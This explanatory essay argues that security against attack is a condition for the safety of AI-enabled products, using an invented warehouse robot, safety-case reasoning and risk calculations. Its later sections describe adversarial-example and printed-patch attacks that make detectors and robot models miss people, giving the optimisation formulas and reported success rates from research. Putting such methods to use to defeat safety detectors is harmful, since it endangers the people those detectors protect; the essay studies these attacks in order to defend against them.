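# Security against attack as a condition for the safety of AI-enabled products

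## Safety, security and AI-enabled products

An AI-enabled product is a physical product or piece of software that uses a machine-learning model to perform some function. Examples include driver assistance systems, programs that read medical scans and mobile robots. In some of these products, a wrong output can injure someone. Wrong outputs can come from a defect, an unlucky situation, or a person who tampers with the model, its input or the computers around it. Engineers and regulators therefore increasingly treat protection against attack as a necessary condition for calling a product safe.

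*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) described safety and security as separate disciplines, each with its own regulation, standards and engineering culture. For a long time this separation did little harm in factories, because manufacturers kept industrial robots behind barriers and did not connect them directly to outside computers. The Austrian institute Joanneum Research points out that this arrangement ends once robots share a workspace with people and join a network. DGUV's *Safety und Security in der vernetzten Produktion* (2024), a draft guide from the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a similar history for machines in general, most of which ran as standalone systems, so safety specialists could concentrate on faults.

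### A warehouse robot

The example here is an invented robot, a low, wheeled platform that carries up to 300 kilograms of goods at about 1.5 metres per second through warehouse aisles where people also walk. A camera at the front takes ten images a second. A machine-learning model, the person detector, processes each image and outputs a score for every spot that resembles a person. If a score exceeds a fixed threshold and the spot lies in the robot's path, a few lines of ordinary code cut the motors and apply the brakes. A central server sends the robot its orders and occasional software updates over the warehouse's wireless network.

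A light barrier is a simpler way to stop a machine, which halts when something interrupts the beam. KAN, a German commission that deals with standards for safety at work, gives this example in *Aspects of safety and security in the emergence of Industrie 4.0*. But a light barrier cannot tell a worker from a shelf, and a robot that stopped for every object would never reach its load. In its principles for the use of AI, DGUV prefers classical technology wherever it can solve the task, but adds that this advice reflects the present state of the art and may have to change. Many real warehouse robots carry a laser scanner or a bumper in addition to a camera. The invented robot has only a camera, so no other sensor can make up for a failure of the detector.

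### What the two words mean

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk that a product harms people, whatever the cause. The word "unacceptable" is needed because no moving machine is entirely free of risk. Security, which legal texts mostly call "cybersecurity", is the protection of a product and its data against deliberate interference. Bloomfield and colleagues give the rough rule that safety protects the environment from the system and security protects the system from the environment. For safety, the robot's environment is above all the worker in the aisle. For security, it is anyone who can reach the wireless network, the update file or the space in front of the camera, which may well include the same worker.

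German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, so engineers add prefixes to distinguish them. Fraunhofer SIT's *Eberbacher Gespräch zu »Sicherheit in der Industrie 4.0«* (2013), which presents the results of a one-day workshop of industry, research and government, uses *Betriebssicherheit* (operational safety) for the protection of people, environment and plant from more or less random faults, and *Angriffssicherheit* (security against attack) for protection against saboteurs, spies and organised crime. According to the report, industry had until then understood *Sicherheit* almost entirely in the operational sense. This older usage differs from the definition of safety given above because it limits safety to harm from a particular kind of cause. A robot that runs over a worker because someone altered its software has had a safety failure if safety means freedom from unacceptable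 risk whatever the cause, but not if it means protection from random faults. English has two words, but their usage is still not settled. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, complain that people who discuss the risks of AI sometimes use the two terms interchangeably.

Security specialists usually divide security into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody can alter it unnoticed) and availability (the system works when people need it). According to Fraunhofer SIT, office IT operators prioritise integrity and confidentiality, and sometimes switch off a non-critical system that is under attack. In production, the first aim is to protect people, the environment and the plant from physical damage, so integrity and availability rank higher. Altering the robot's detection threshold can injure someone, whereas stealing a copy of its camera footage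 does not. Confidentiality still matters, because leaked product details can help an attacker prepare a worse attack, as Bloomfield and colleagues note.

### Hazards, vulnerabilities and attackers

A hazard is a potential source of harm. The warehouse robot's main hazard is a loaded platform moving towards a person. The manufacturer cannot eliminate this hazard through design, because the robot has to move. The manufacturer therefore adds a safety function, a function whose failure can directly lead to injury, which detects a person and stops the robot.

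A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. If the warehouse robot installs any update file without checking who produced it, that weakness harms nobody by itself. In *Vorstellung FBHM-102 Safety und Security*, a talk for machine safety specialists, Eberle (2025) said that security weaknesses create no new hazards, but that a hazard controlled by technical measures can take effect again when someone corrupts those measures. The moving platform fits this rule well, but a protective measure that is itself dangerous fits it less well. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher analysed a self-driving research vehicle that makes an emergency stop when its cruise control fails. They counted too frequent stops as a hazard because stopping in the middle of a junction is dangerous. Similarly, an attacker could endanger people near the robot by making it brake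 sharply under a tall load. Eberle could fairly reply that sharp braking was already a hazard before the attack.

A machine's exposure to attack depends a good deal on how its controls work. DGUV regards security measures as unnecessary for machines that run on relays or on electronics that nobody can reprogram. Any programmable control has at least one interface for loading programs, so someone with a laptop or a USB stick can change its behaviour even if the machine has no network connection. The control may also already contain harmful code when it is delivered. If machines are networked, such a change can spread from one to the next. If they are linked to higher-level computers, which may be on the internet, it can come from anywhere. The warehouse robot is in this last group, which is the most exposed.

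Whether a vulnerability matters also depends on the threat model, a stated assumption about who attacks and with what access, knowledge and resources. Safety engineers often leave assumptions about the environment implicit. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this is inadequate once attackers are considered, and that the manufacturer has to write down what kind of attacker it expects and how far it relies on protection outside the product, such as a guarded building. For the research vehicle, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the system, because an adversary can buy a vehicle once it is on sale, study it and rehearse on it. The same is true of a commercially sold robot. Assuming a weaker attacker, such as a visitor with a printed poster and no network access, would give a much more favourable result for the same machine, and a buyer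 can learn little from either result without knowing the assumption behind it.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing under disturbance. *Artificial Intelligence*, from Germany's federal cyber security agency (BSI), gives the example of traffic sign recognition, which has to work in bad weather and when the camera or sign is dirty or damaged. BSI treats attacks on AI separately. Like BSI, the EU AI Act uses "robustness" for unintended disturbance, but machine-learning researchers also apply the word to attacks. A manufacturer may therefore truthfully call a person detector robust after testing it in dust and dim light, without testing it against any attacks.

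### Learned and programmed behaviour

A light barrier's logic has only two possible inputs, beam whole and beam broken, so an engineer can write down the right response to each and check it. The person detector's behaviour comes from data. Its developers collected many images in which people had marked every human figure, and a training procedure adjusted the model's internal numbers until its outputs agreed with the marks. Müller-Quade (2019), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und IT-Sicherheit*, describes machine learning in general as pattern recognition that turns many examples into a model for new and unknown situations. No written specification lists every input the detector must handle, and nobody could write one. A small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, each with 256 possible values, and "a person in the robot's path" does not translate into a rule about those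 numbers. Testers check a sample of images and have to infer how the detector will handle the rest. There may be what Müller-Quade calls blind spots between the images they checked, where a slight manipulation of the input produces a wrong output for reasons that people can hardly follow. BSI holds that existing standards for conventional IT do not transfer directly to AI systems, and that auditors need suitable test criteria, methods and tools before they can certify such systems.

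### Three causes of one missed person

The robot might fail to stop for a worker standing in its path because a part has broken. For example, vibration could loosen the camera cable, and the computer could keep processing the last image it received, which showed an empty aisle. The detector would then work as designed and report nobody. Safety engineers have long experience with random hardware faults like this. They estimate how often a part fails, and they add a second part or a check that reveals the failure.

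The score may also stay below the threshold when nothing is broken. For example, the worker may be kneeling behind a roll of reflective film, so that the camera picks up one shoulder and a distorted mirror image of the shelves, and the training images contained no such scene. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on learning systems, considers a learning system acceptable only if it causes no harm in events like this, which nobody anticipated during development. This criterion is hard to meet, or even to test, because developers cannot collect images of scenes that have not occurred to them.

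An attacker might also make the detector miss the worker by putting a carefully computed pattern in front of the camera, raising the detection threshold over the network, or replacing the camera's images with a recording of an empty aisle. The outcome for the worker is the same as with the loose cable.

Suppose the camera first shows the worker at a distance of six metres and the robot needs one metre to stop. The robot covers the five metres in between in 3.3 seconds, during which the detector processes about 33 images, and a single correct detection is enough. If the detector missed a person in one image out of twenty, and each miss were independent, the chance of 33 misses in a row would be 0.05 to the power of 33, or roughly 1 in 10 to the power of 43. But the misses are not independent in any of the three cases, because the frozen picture is the same all 33 times, the film hides the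 worker in every frame, and the attacker makes sure that the trick keeps working. A manufacturer can at least try to estimate from experience how often loose cables and odd scenes occur, but an attacker picks the time and place, and can repeat a successful attack on other robots of the same model.

The causes also need different remedies, even when the detector receives an identical picture. In their analysis of the research vehicle, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher listed a hardware fault and an attack as possible contributors to the same hazard, and recommended checking that the camera feed is active and the image quality is good enough. On the robot, such checks would catch the loose cable but probably not a sharp, moving recording of an empty aisle.

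Data in transit poses the same problem. A checksum, a short number that a program computes from the data, reveals accidental corruption, but an attacker who changes the data can compute a new checksum to match. A message authentication code also depends on a secret key, so an attacker without the key cannot produce a valid code for the false images. The code does not protect the worker behind the film, or guard against a pattern that someone holds up to the lens, because in both cases the camera has sent a genuine image.

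### How product safety regulation works

Product safety law requires the manufacturer to address such failures before the product goes on the market. For a machine in the European Union, the manufacturer starts with a risk assessment. It lists the hazards, estimates how severe and how likely the harm from each could be, and reduces the risk, by changing the design if possible and otherwise by adding guards and safety functions. It must then warn users of the residual risk that remains. Technical standards describe accepted ways to do this work. European standards bodies write some of them, called harmonised standards, at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The next step is conformity assessment, in which the manufacturer or, for certain products, an independent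 body shows that the product meets the legal requirements. Once the product is on the market, public authorities carry out market surveillance. They inspect and test products, follow up accident reports, and can order a manufacturer to withdraw a dangerous product from sale or recall it from its owners.

For machines, this procedure has traditionally dealt with failures that occur without outside interference, which DGUV lists as hardware faults, software faults and operating errors. The loose cable clearly fits that list and the kneeling worker arguably does, but the attacker does not. From 20 January 2027, EU machinery law will expressly require manufacturers to deal with attackers.

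## Why a safety claim depends on security

A manufacturer that wants others to accept its product as safe has to give reasons, and the fullest way to do so is a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe in a stated use and environment. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, military systems, offshore oil installations, railways and nuclear plants all need an explicit safety case. The maker of the warehouse robot may never have to write one, but it relies on the same kind of argument whenever it tells a customer that people can safely walk in the aisles.

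### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers often build the case for a product's safety from claims, arguments and evidence, terms that Bloomfield and colleagues explained in a 2016 article. A claim is a statement about the product that others are asked to accept, such as "the robot stops before it touches a person". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, including test results, design documents and experience from earlier use. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Suppose the robot's person detector found the person in 9,999 of 10,000 staged encounters. This result supports a claim about the customer's warehouse only if the staged encounters resemble the real ones there, so the engineers have to show in their argument that they do. A top-level claim is usually too vague for any test to support, so engineers break it into subclaims until evidence can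 support each one. A claim that they assert without support is an assumption.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes the complaint that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that such cases have worked well for traditional safety-critical systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning and for security applications. It recommends actively searching for "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. If a safety case does not address attackers, the possibility of an attack is an obvious defeater. The 2016 article calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it was written without considering the impact of security.

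### Adding an attacker to the case

Bloomfield and colleagues examined how much of a safety case would have to change, using an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient at a set rate. The outline covered only benign events. Its top claim is that the device in use delivers its service properly, which splits into claims about the present and the future. The claim about the present depends on trained users, a correct configuration and a supply chain that delivers a device equivalent to the one evaluated. The evaluated device must have the right safety properties, a suitable design and no untreated hazards or vulnerabilities.

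The hazards stay the same when the analysis includes attackers, but the estimates of how likely a hazard is to cause an accident may change, because the original estimates assumed that nobody in the environment meant harm.

The manufacturer has to add a threat model at the top of the case. Bloomfield and colleagues also add a claim that the device does not help anyone attack it or other systems. A robot with a weak wireless password could fail to meet this claim without touching a person, if an intruder used the password to reach the central server and, through it, every other robot in the building.

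Taking attackers into account does not change the wording of the claim about configuration, but it does require more proof. The manufacturer already has to show that an installer is unlikely to enter the wrong detection threshold by mistake. It now also has to show that no unauthorised person can change the threshold, for example by restricting access to the configuration tools and having a second person check each change.

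Bloomfield and colleagues single out the supply chain as especially important for security. Even without malice, small software changes can make it hard to show that the delivered device is equivalent to the evaluated one. This is harder still for a learned detector, because nobody can tell how it will behave by reading the numbers in its model file. If someone swaps that file between the laboratory and the warehouse, the test reports will still be accurate for the detector that was tested, but the robot will be running a different one.

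An attacker can also corrupt the evidence for a safety claim. Safety standards require developers to justify their trust in software tools, but Bloomfield and colleagues add that a tool could be made to insert malicious code or to leave a problem unreported. A compromised test program could report 9,999 successful detections whatever the detector did.

A safety claim about the future normally covers events such as component failures and changes in the surroundings. But attackers become more capable over time and protective measures weaken as technology changes, which may shorten the equipment's service life. StJohn-Green argues in *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* that a company cannot rely only on scheduled security risk assessments, because a newly discovered vulnerability can invalidate the last one overnight.

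Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that a significant portion of the safety case would have to address security explicitly, sometimes with substantial changes to the design. They analysed an outline for a generic device, so their analysis shows where attackers affect the argument but not how much they add to the risk.

### A calculation with two channels

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the manufacturer adds a laser scanner to the robot, with its own computer and its own connection to the brakes. The robot now has two channels, either of which can stop it. The camera's detector misses a person in the robot's path for the whole encounter once in 10⁴ encounters, and the scanner does so once in 10³. If the two failures are independent, both channels miss the same person once in ten million encounters (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷).

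Now suppose that an attack takes place in a share *a* of encounters and defeats both channels with probability *s*. The probability that the robot fails to stop is then approximately

risk = (1 − *a*) · 10⁻⁷ + *a* · *s*

The first term covers random failures and the second covers attacks. With *a* = 10⁻⁵ and *s* = 0.5, the attack term is 5 · 10⁻⁶, which is 50 times the random term. In a fleet of robots with 10,000 encounters a day, both channels would fail together by chance about once in 1,000 days. On average, there would be an attack every ten days and a successful one every twenty days.

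The attack term is so large because an attacker can make both channels fail at once, even if their failures are otherwise independent. If each successful attack defeats both channels, the camera's overall miss rate rises by only 5 per cent, from 1 to 1.05 in 10,000, and the scanner's rises by 0.5 per cent. Someone who monitored each channel separately would hardly notice the difference, but the rate at which both fail together rises 51-fold. Multiplying the two rates was valid only if a failure of one channel did not make a failure of the other more likely.

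Making a channel more reliable does little to reduce this risk. A scanner that failed ten times less often would lower the total from 5.1 · 10⁻⁶ to 5.01 · 10⁻⁶, or by less than 2 per cent. By contrast, the original robot with only a camera misses one person in 10,000 by chance, and attacks at the same rate would add at most a tenth to that, even if they always succeeded. Security therefore matters most for products whose makers claim a very low rate of accidental failure.

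The random term is probably too low. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, warn that claims of independent failure are hard to justify and rarely, if ever, correct. In experiments, failures of different versions of the same software were quite strongly correlated, although systems that combined several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions. In the warehouse, a roll of reflective film might both deflect the scanner's laser and confuse the camera. If such common causes raised the random term tenfold, to 10⁻⁶, the attack term would still be five times as large.

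Industrial plants have the same weakness. StJohn-Green points out that conventional safety analysis assumes that components fail independently and at random, and that people are honest and well-intentioned. An attacker could command pumps to set up oscillations while also making the sensors misread. In the one well-documented attack on a safety system that he describes, the intruder targeted a Triconex controller, which shuts down an industrial process when it becomes dangerous. The controller's triple-redundant design revealed the attack, but only because the intruder apparently made a mistake that set off an integrity check. At least one vendor has since advised customers not to leave such systems permanently connected to the network of the controls they supervise.

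The success rate of an attack on two different sensors is much less certain. Self-driving cars provide the closest evidence, because many combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used an optimisation procedure to alter the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, until a system using both sensors no longer detected them. They tested three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes, against software from two open-source driving systems, and the attack succeeded in more than 90 per cent of cases. In a simulator, a car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. In a small-scale physical test with 20 randomly chosen positions, the attack succeeded against both sensors in 85 to 90 per cent of cases.

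These figures do not transfer directly to the robot. Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the software, and they tested whether an object could escape detection, not whether it could hide a person standing nearby. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) examined attackers who do not know the model and can only inject false laser signals. Combining sensors can make such attacks much less successful as long as one sensor is not compromised, but false signals that are consistent with the camera image can still get through. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle sensors and found that most targeted a single sensor and that real-world testing was limited. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a coordinated attack on both sensors, but the experiments only emulated the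 sensors' outputs and left physical tests to future work. Two different sensors can therefore fail together under attack, but the value of 0.5 for *s* remains an assumption.

### Four objections

Security is only one of several conditions necessary for safety, so a secure product can still be unsafe. Control Global's *Secure-by-design is not the same as safe-by-design*, a 2024 blog post, describes an iPhone app that controlled insulin pumps by Bluetooth. The app repeatedly crashed and was restarted by the phone, and the extra radio traffic drained the pump's battery until insulin delivery stopped. By 15 April 2024 there were 224 reported injuries. According to the post, the app and pump were secure and the vendor had done cybersecurity testing. This is a good reason not to treat a security certificate as proof of safety, but it does not refute the argument that safety requires security. In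 the calculation, perfect security would remove the attack term and leave the random term unchanged.

Many vulnerabilities do not affect safety. Someone who reads the robot's delivery log may learn how much the warehouse ships, but nobody gets hurt. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for this by dividing the claim "the system is safe and secure" into issues of security only, issues of safety only, and issues of both. The delivery log is a security issue only, the loose camera cable is a safety issue only, and an update file that the robot installs without checking is both.

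A vulnerability belongs in the safety case if there is a credible path from it to a hazard, and this can be misjudged in either direction. A flaw in the delivery log's software may be a safety issue after all if the server that stores the log also distributes the robot's updates. *Safety Graph* (2026), on industrial plants, assumes an attacker who already has access to the plant's IT systems, perhaps through a phishing email, and whose actions there can create the conditions for a dangerous fault in the physical process. Conversely, a dramatic demonstration may have little to do with the real product. At a conference in 2013, Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to support his claim that an Android phone could hijack an aircraft. Bloomfield and colleagues respond that a proper analysis would show the simulated conditions to be unrealistic, and that the hack would not work on certified flight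 systems.

Safety cannot require perfect security, because then nobody could sell any networked product as safe. Müller-Quade considers complete protection possible at best in theory and only for very short periods, because the components of IT systems keep changing. Operators often install security updates late because they first have to test them and wait for a maintenance window, and some older industrial systems can no longer be updated. But Littlewood and Strigini observe that no system is completely safe or completely reliable either. Safety engineers therefore ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and they can ask the same about the risk from attacks. A designer can also add an independent safeguard so that safety depends less on the security of the AI.

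Keeping risk to an acceptable level is still difficult. Safety engineers often aim to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be difficult to demonstrate for security risks. StJohn-Green suggests that some advanced networked technology should perhaps stay out of safety-critical systems for now, because engineers don't yet know how to make it safe and secure enough.

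The last objection is that nobody can estimate the number *a* from past experience, because attackers choose their targets and adapt to the defences. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, report that for this reason a committee of the US National Research Council considered it problematic to assign probabilities to terrorist attacks. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how an estimate can become wrong because the attacker learns of it. If a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking always picks the third, the two attacks ranked most likely will never happen.

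Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may have better information than the defender. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success by the defender's estimate and plan B a 60 per cent chance, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. Concentrating on B would be best if the attacker knew only these chances, since the attacker would then choose B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40 per cent chance that the attacker will switch to A. Protecting against both plans then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for concentrating on B.

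Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless defend the use of probability for deliberate attacks. Attackers act on purpose, but they are uncertain about the system, and its owner is uncertain about what they will do and when. Probability is a way to reason about this uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini concede that estimates vary greatly in quality. Vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data, but extrapolating from past cases to a single attack by a hostile government is close to impossible. The main point Littlewood and Strigini make is that an engineer may not need an exact estimate, because one design can be better than another over a wide range of probabilities. Brown and Cox similarly recommend identifying the range of possible probabilities and choosing the option with the best worst case.

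Suppose the robot's manufacturer can afford either a scanner that fails one-tenth as often or protection that reduces an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.05. The table gives the expected number of encounters, out of 100 million, in which both channels miss the person.

| Share of encounters with an attack | No improvement | Better scanner | Better protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 10.5 | 1.5 | 10.05 |
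| 1 in 5 million | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 in 1 million | 60 | 51 | 15 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 510 | 501 | 60 |

The manufacturer can make this choice without knowing *a* precisely. Protection is better whenever attacks occur in more than one in five million encounters, which is more than one attack every 500 days for the fleet with 10,000 encounters a day. If attacks are extremely rare, protection leads to about 9 more failures per 100 million encounters than the better scanner. If they occur in one encounter in 100,000, it leads to 441 fewer. The figure of 0.05 must refer to the best attack still available, because if the manufacturer secures the wireless network and the attacker switches to a computed pattern that fools both sensors, *s* may hardly fall.

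Because of this objection, a safety case cannot treat *a* as a fixed property of the product, like the failure rate of a part. Littlewood and Strigini note that once intruders discover a weakness, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. A safety case that relies on a low value of *a* would then be out of date within days.

### Two readings of "precondition"

The subtitle of the 2013 paper by Bloomfield and colleagues is "If it's not secure, it's not safe". Read strictly, this means that any vulnerability makes a product unsafe. That standard would ban every networked product and treat a leaked delivery log like a forged software update. EU Cyber Direct's *No Safety Without Cybersecure AI* has a similarly absolute title, although the text calls for better policy and standards, not perfect security. It also quotes an EU white paper on AI that counts cybersecurity issues as part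 of safety.

On a moderate reading, a product is acceptably safe only if the parts its safety relies on are adequately secure against a stated threat model. This reading answers all four objections because it allows for other causes of injury, excludes vulnerabilities with no credible path to a hazard, and accepts some residual risk. It also requires a description of the attackers the product must withstand rather than a precise forecast of attacks.

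The safety claim then depends heavily on that description. *Safety Graph* excludes zero-day exploits, which are attacks that use previously unknown flaws. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) gives the example of a security case that assumes attackers have no physical access to the system. That assumption may be reasonable for a computer in a locked room, but it would be false for a robot that workers walk past all day. A manufacturer could meet the moderate condition on paper by assuming a weak attacker. To prevent this, Bloomfield and colleagues require a justification that the attacks analyzed adequately represent the possible ones.

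This justification can only be provisional. Security engineers draw attack trees, which are diagrams of the ways an attacker could reach a goal, but StJohn-Green points out that nobody can show that such a tree is complete. If someone finds a new way to replace the detector's model file over the wireless network, the manufacturer has to reopen the safety case, even if every robot in the warehouse still works as it did before.

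## How an attack on a model becomes a physical danger

An attack on the person detector injures a worker only if several things happen in turn. The attacker needs access to something the detector depends on, such as the scene in front of the camera, the training images or the model file. The detector must then give a wrong output, the robot's other software must act on it, and a worker must be in the way and unable to step aside. Most published experiments measure only how often the model's output is wrong or a task fails, so a 90 per cent attack success rate does not mean a 90 per cent chance of injury.

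### Why learned models are vulnerable

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a review from the BSI, traces the weakness of learned models to three properties. One is the enormous number of possible inputs. Even LeNet-5, a small model that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, can receive 2 to the power of 6,272 different images. By the same count, the warehouse robot's camera can produce 2 to the power of 7,372,800. Pictures of real scenes make up a tiny share of these, and the training images are a sample of that share. The model therefore learns only a rough approximation of the true boundary between images with and without a person.

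In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The altered input, called an adversarial example, lies where the model's learned decision boundary differs from the true one. According to Berghoff and colleagues, such inputs rarely occur by chance, but an attacker can search for them efficiently. A test with 10,000 staged encounters may contain none of them.

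Learned models are opaque. VGG-16, for example, uses about 135 million internal numbers to recognise objects. An engineer can therefore notice an attack only when the model behaves wrongly, and perhaps not even then. A model also depends on its training data, and developers often save money by using data and pre-trained models from other companies. Anyone who can tamper with this data or these models can influence the finished product.

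Berghoff and colleagues recommend the simplest model that solves the problem well enough, much as DGUV prefers classical technology. Simple decision rules often perform as well as a large neural network on data in tables, but they cannot match one in computer vision.

### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

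An attack on integrity makes the model give the output the attacker wants, such as "nobody" when a worker is in the aisle. An attack on availability prevents a system from delivering its results reliably and on time. This can also be dangerous. If a detector took a second per image instead of a tenth, the robot would travel 1.5 metres between results, which is more than the one metre it needs to stop. Attacks on privacy extract training data or details of the model. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse as a fourth goal.

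Attacks range from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. White-box attacks are useful for studying the worst case, but black-box attacks are more realistic. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also compute an adversarial example on a similar model and try it on the target, which often works even if the two models differ in design. Keeping the detector's model file secret therefore gives only partial protection.

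Evasion happens after deployment, and poisoning happens during training. Vassilev and colleagues cover prompt injection in the part of their taxonomy on generative AI, but they leave ordinary intrusion into the computers around a model to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. That boundary is sensible for a document on machine learning, but a manufacturer that used the taxonomy as a complete list of threats would overlook intrusion, the attack that requires the least knowledge of AI.

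### Objects placed in the scene

An attacker can fool the warehouse robot's detector without access to the robot's computers by placing a printed pattern or a specially shaped object where the camera will record it. Computing the pattern requires some knowledge of the detector or of a similar model. When the attack works, the robot fails to detect people, and its loaded platform keeps moving towards a worker.

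The textbook formulation of evasion is an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the change δ, within a permitted set Δ, that maximises the model's loss:

max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), over all δ in Δ

Here *x* is the original image, *y* is the correct answer ("person here") and *f* is the model. The loss *L* measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. Developers train the model by adjusting it to lower the loss, while the attacker leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The set Δ of allowed changes might include changes of at most two steps out of 256 in each pixel value, or any change inside a small square. A larger set can only help the attacker, so a success rate means little unless the researchers also state Δ.

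A simplified detector shows why tiny changes can be enough to evade detection. Suppose its score were a weighted sum of all 921,600 pixel values, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. If random noise moved every value up or down by one step, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about √921,600 = 960 times the size of one weight. An attacker who chose the direction of every step to lower the score would shift it by 921,600 times the size of one weight, 960 times as much as the noise. Real detectors are more complicated than a weighted sum, but for small changes, an attacker with full knowledge of the model can still calculate which way to change each pixel value. A manufacturer that tests its detector with random noise therefore learns very little about how easily an attacker could evade it.

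In the physical world, the attacker controls an object and not the pixels. As the robot approaches from six metres to one, a poster becomes six times as wide in the image. Its colours change with the lighting and its shape with the viewing angle. A pattern that works in only one of these views will probably fail in the next. The attacker therefore has to maximise the average loss over many views:

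max average of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*, *p*)), *y*) over all views *t*, over all patterns *p* in *P*

The set *P* contains the patterns that the attacker can print, and *t* produces the image of the scene with the pattern at a given distance, angle and brightness. Vassilev and colleagues list this approach as "expectation over transformation". It takes much more effort than a digital attack because, as Berghoff and colleagues point out, nobody can foresee every viewing angle, temperature and patch of dirt on the sensor, or simulate the quirks of each piece of hardware. But a physical pattern can be visible if nobody is watching, or if passers-by take it for an ordinary sticker.

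Early physical experiments targeted single models. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that made face recognition systems miss the wearer or take them for someone else. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs to make a sign classifier misread them. A later attack called ShapeShifter targeted object detectors, which are harder to fool than classifiers because they examine many regions of an image at different scales. These experiments showed that printed patterns can fool models in the physical world, but several more things must happen before a misread sign causes an accident.

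In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) examined some of those steps in CARLA, a driving simulator. They attacked three complete driving systems from a public research competition without changing the systems' code. Their attacker knew the model that processed the camera images but not the rest of the system, and could place one printed pattern in a public location.

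Patterns designed to stop the car worked against all three systems. The researchers ran the test three times on one of them, with the same result each time, and a pattern of random noise had no effect. Patterns designed to steer the car out of its lane failed at first, even though they changed the model's output. In the two systems that Wong and colleagues analysed in detail, the model predicts a path, and a controller made of ordinary code converts it into steering commands. If the path points too far from the next GPS target, the software steers towards the target instead. One system left its lane only after the researchers switched off this rule. The other still took the turn correctly, probably because of its controller. The GPS rule alone made steering attacks on the first system impossible in at least 30 per cent of the locations in the simulated town.

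This is good evidence that ordinary code behind a model can break the chain. But the code protected only the steering, and an unnecessary stop in moving traffic is also a hazard. The experiment covered only two locations in one town and used research systems that no real car is known to use. Simulated daylight bleached the pattern's colours, so the researchers switched off the simulator's lighting effects on it, which a real attacker could not do. On the other hand, their attacker did not know about the GPS rule, and one who did might find a pattern that stays within its limits. A small mistake can also lead to larger ones because each output affects later inputs, according to *AD²* (2026), an analysis of attacks on the cameras of driving systems.

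A test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) resembles the warehouse more closely. A pedestrian stood still with a pattern printed on A4 paper on their chest while a vehicle approached from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h. The researchers measured the longest unbroken period in which the detector missed the pedestrian completely. They consider the effect strong, but acknowledge that light, background and position may have differed between the recordings with and without the pattern.

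The length of an unbroken run of missed detections is a better measure of safety than the share of images in which the detector fails. The warehouse robot processes about 33 images between the worker coming into view and its last chance to stop in time. If a pattern hid the worker in 90 per cent of images, and the misses were independent, it would hide the worker in all 33 only about 3 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 33). At 99 per cent per image, the figure would be 72 per cent. Misses in successive images tend to occur together, so the real figures would probably be higher. Even a late detection reduces the harm. If the robot detects the worker only half a metre away and brakes evenly, it hits them at about 1.1 metres per second instead of 1.5, with about half the energy.

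Printed patterns can also disrupt robots that run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker could use information from inside the model but could observe only the beginning of a task before choosing one fixed pattern. In simulation, with 1,000 runs for each of four kinds of task, the arm failed in 72 to 90 per cent of runs when the attacker had observed the first 40 images. With only ten images, the failure rate for one kind of task was 33 per cent. Wang and colleagues report that the attack also significantly reduced physical robots' success at their tasks.

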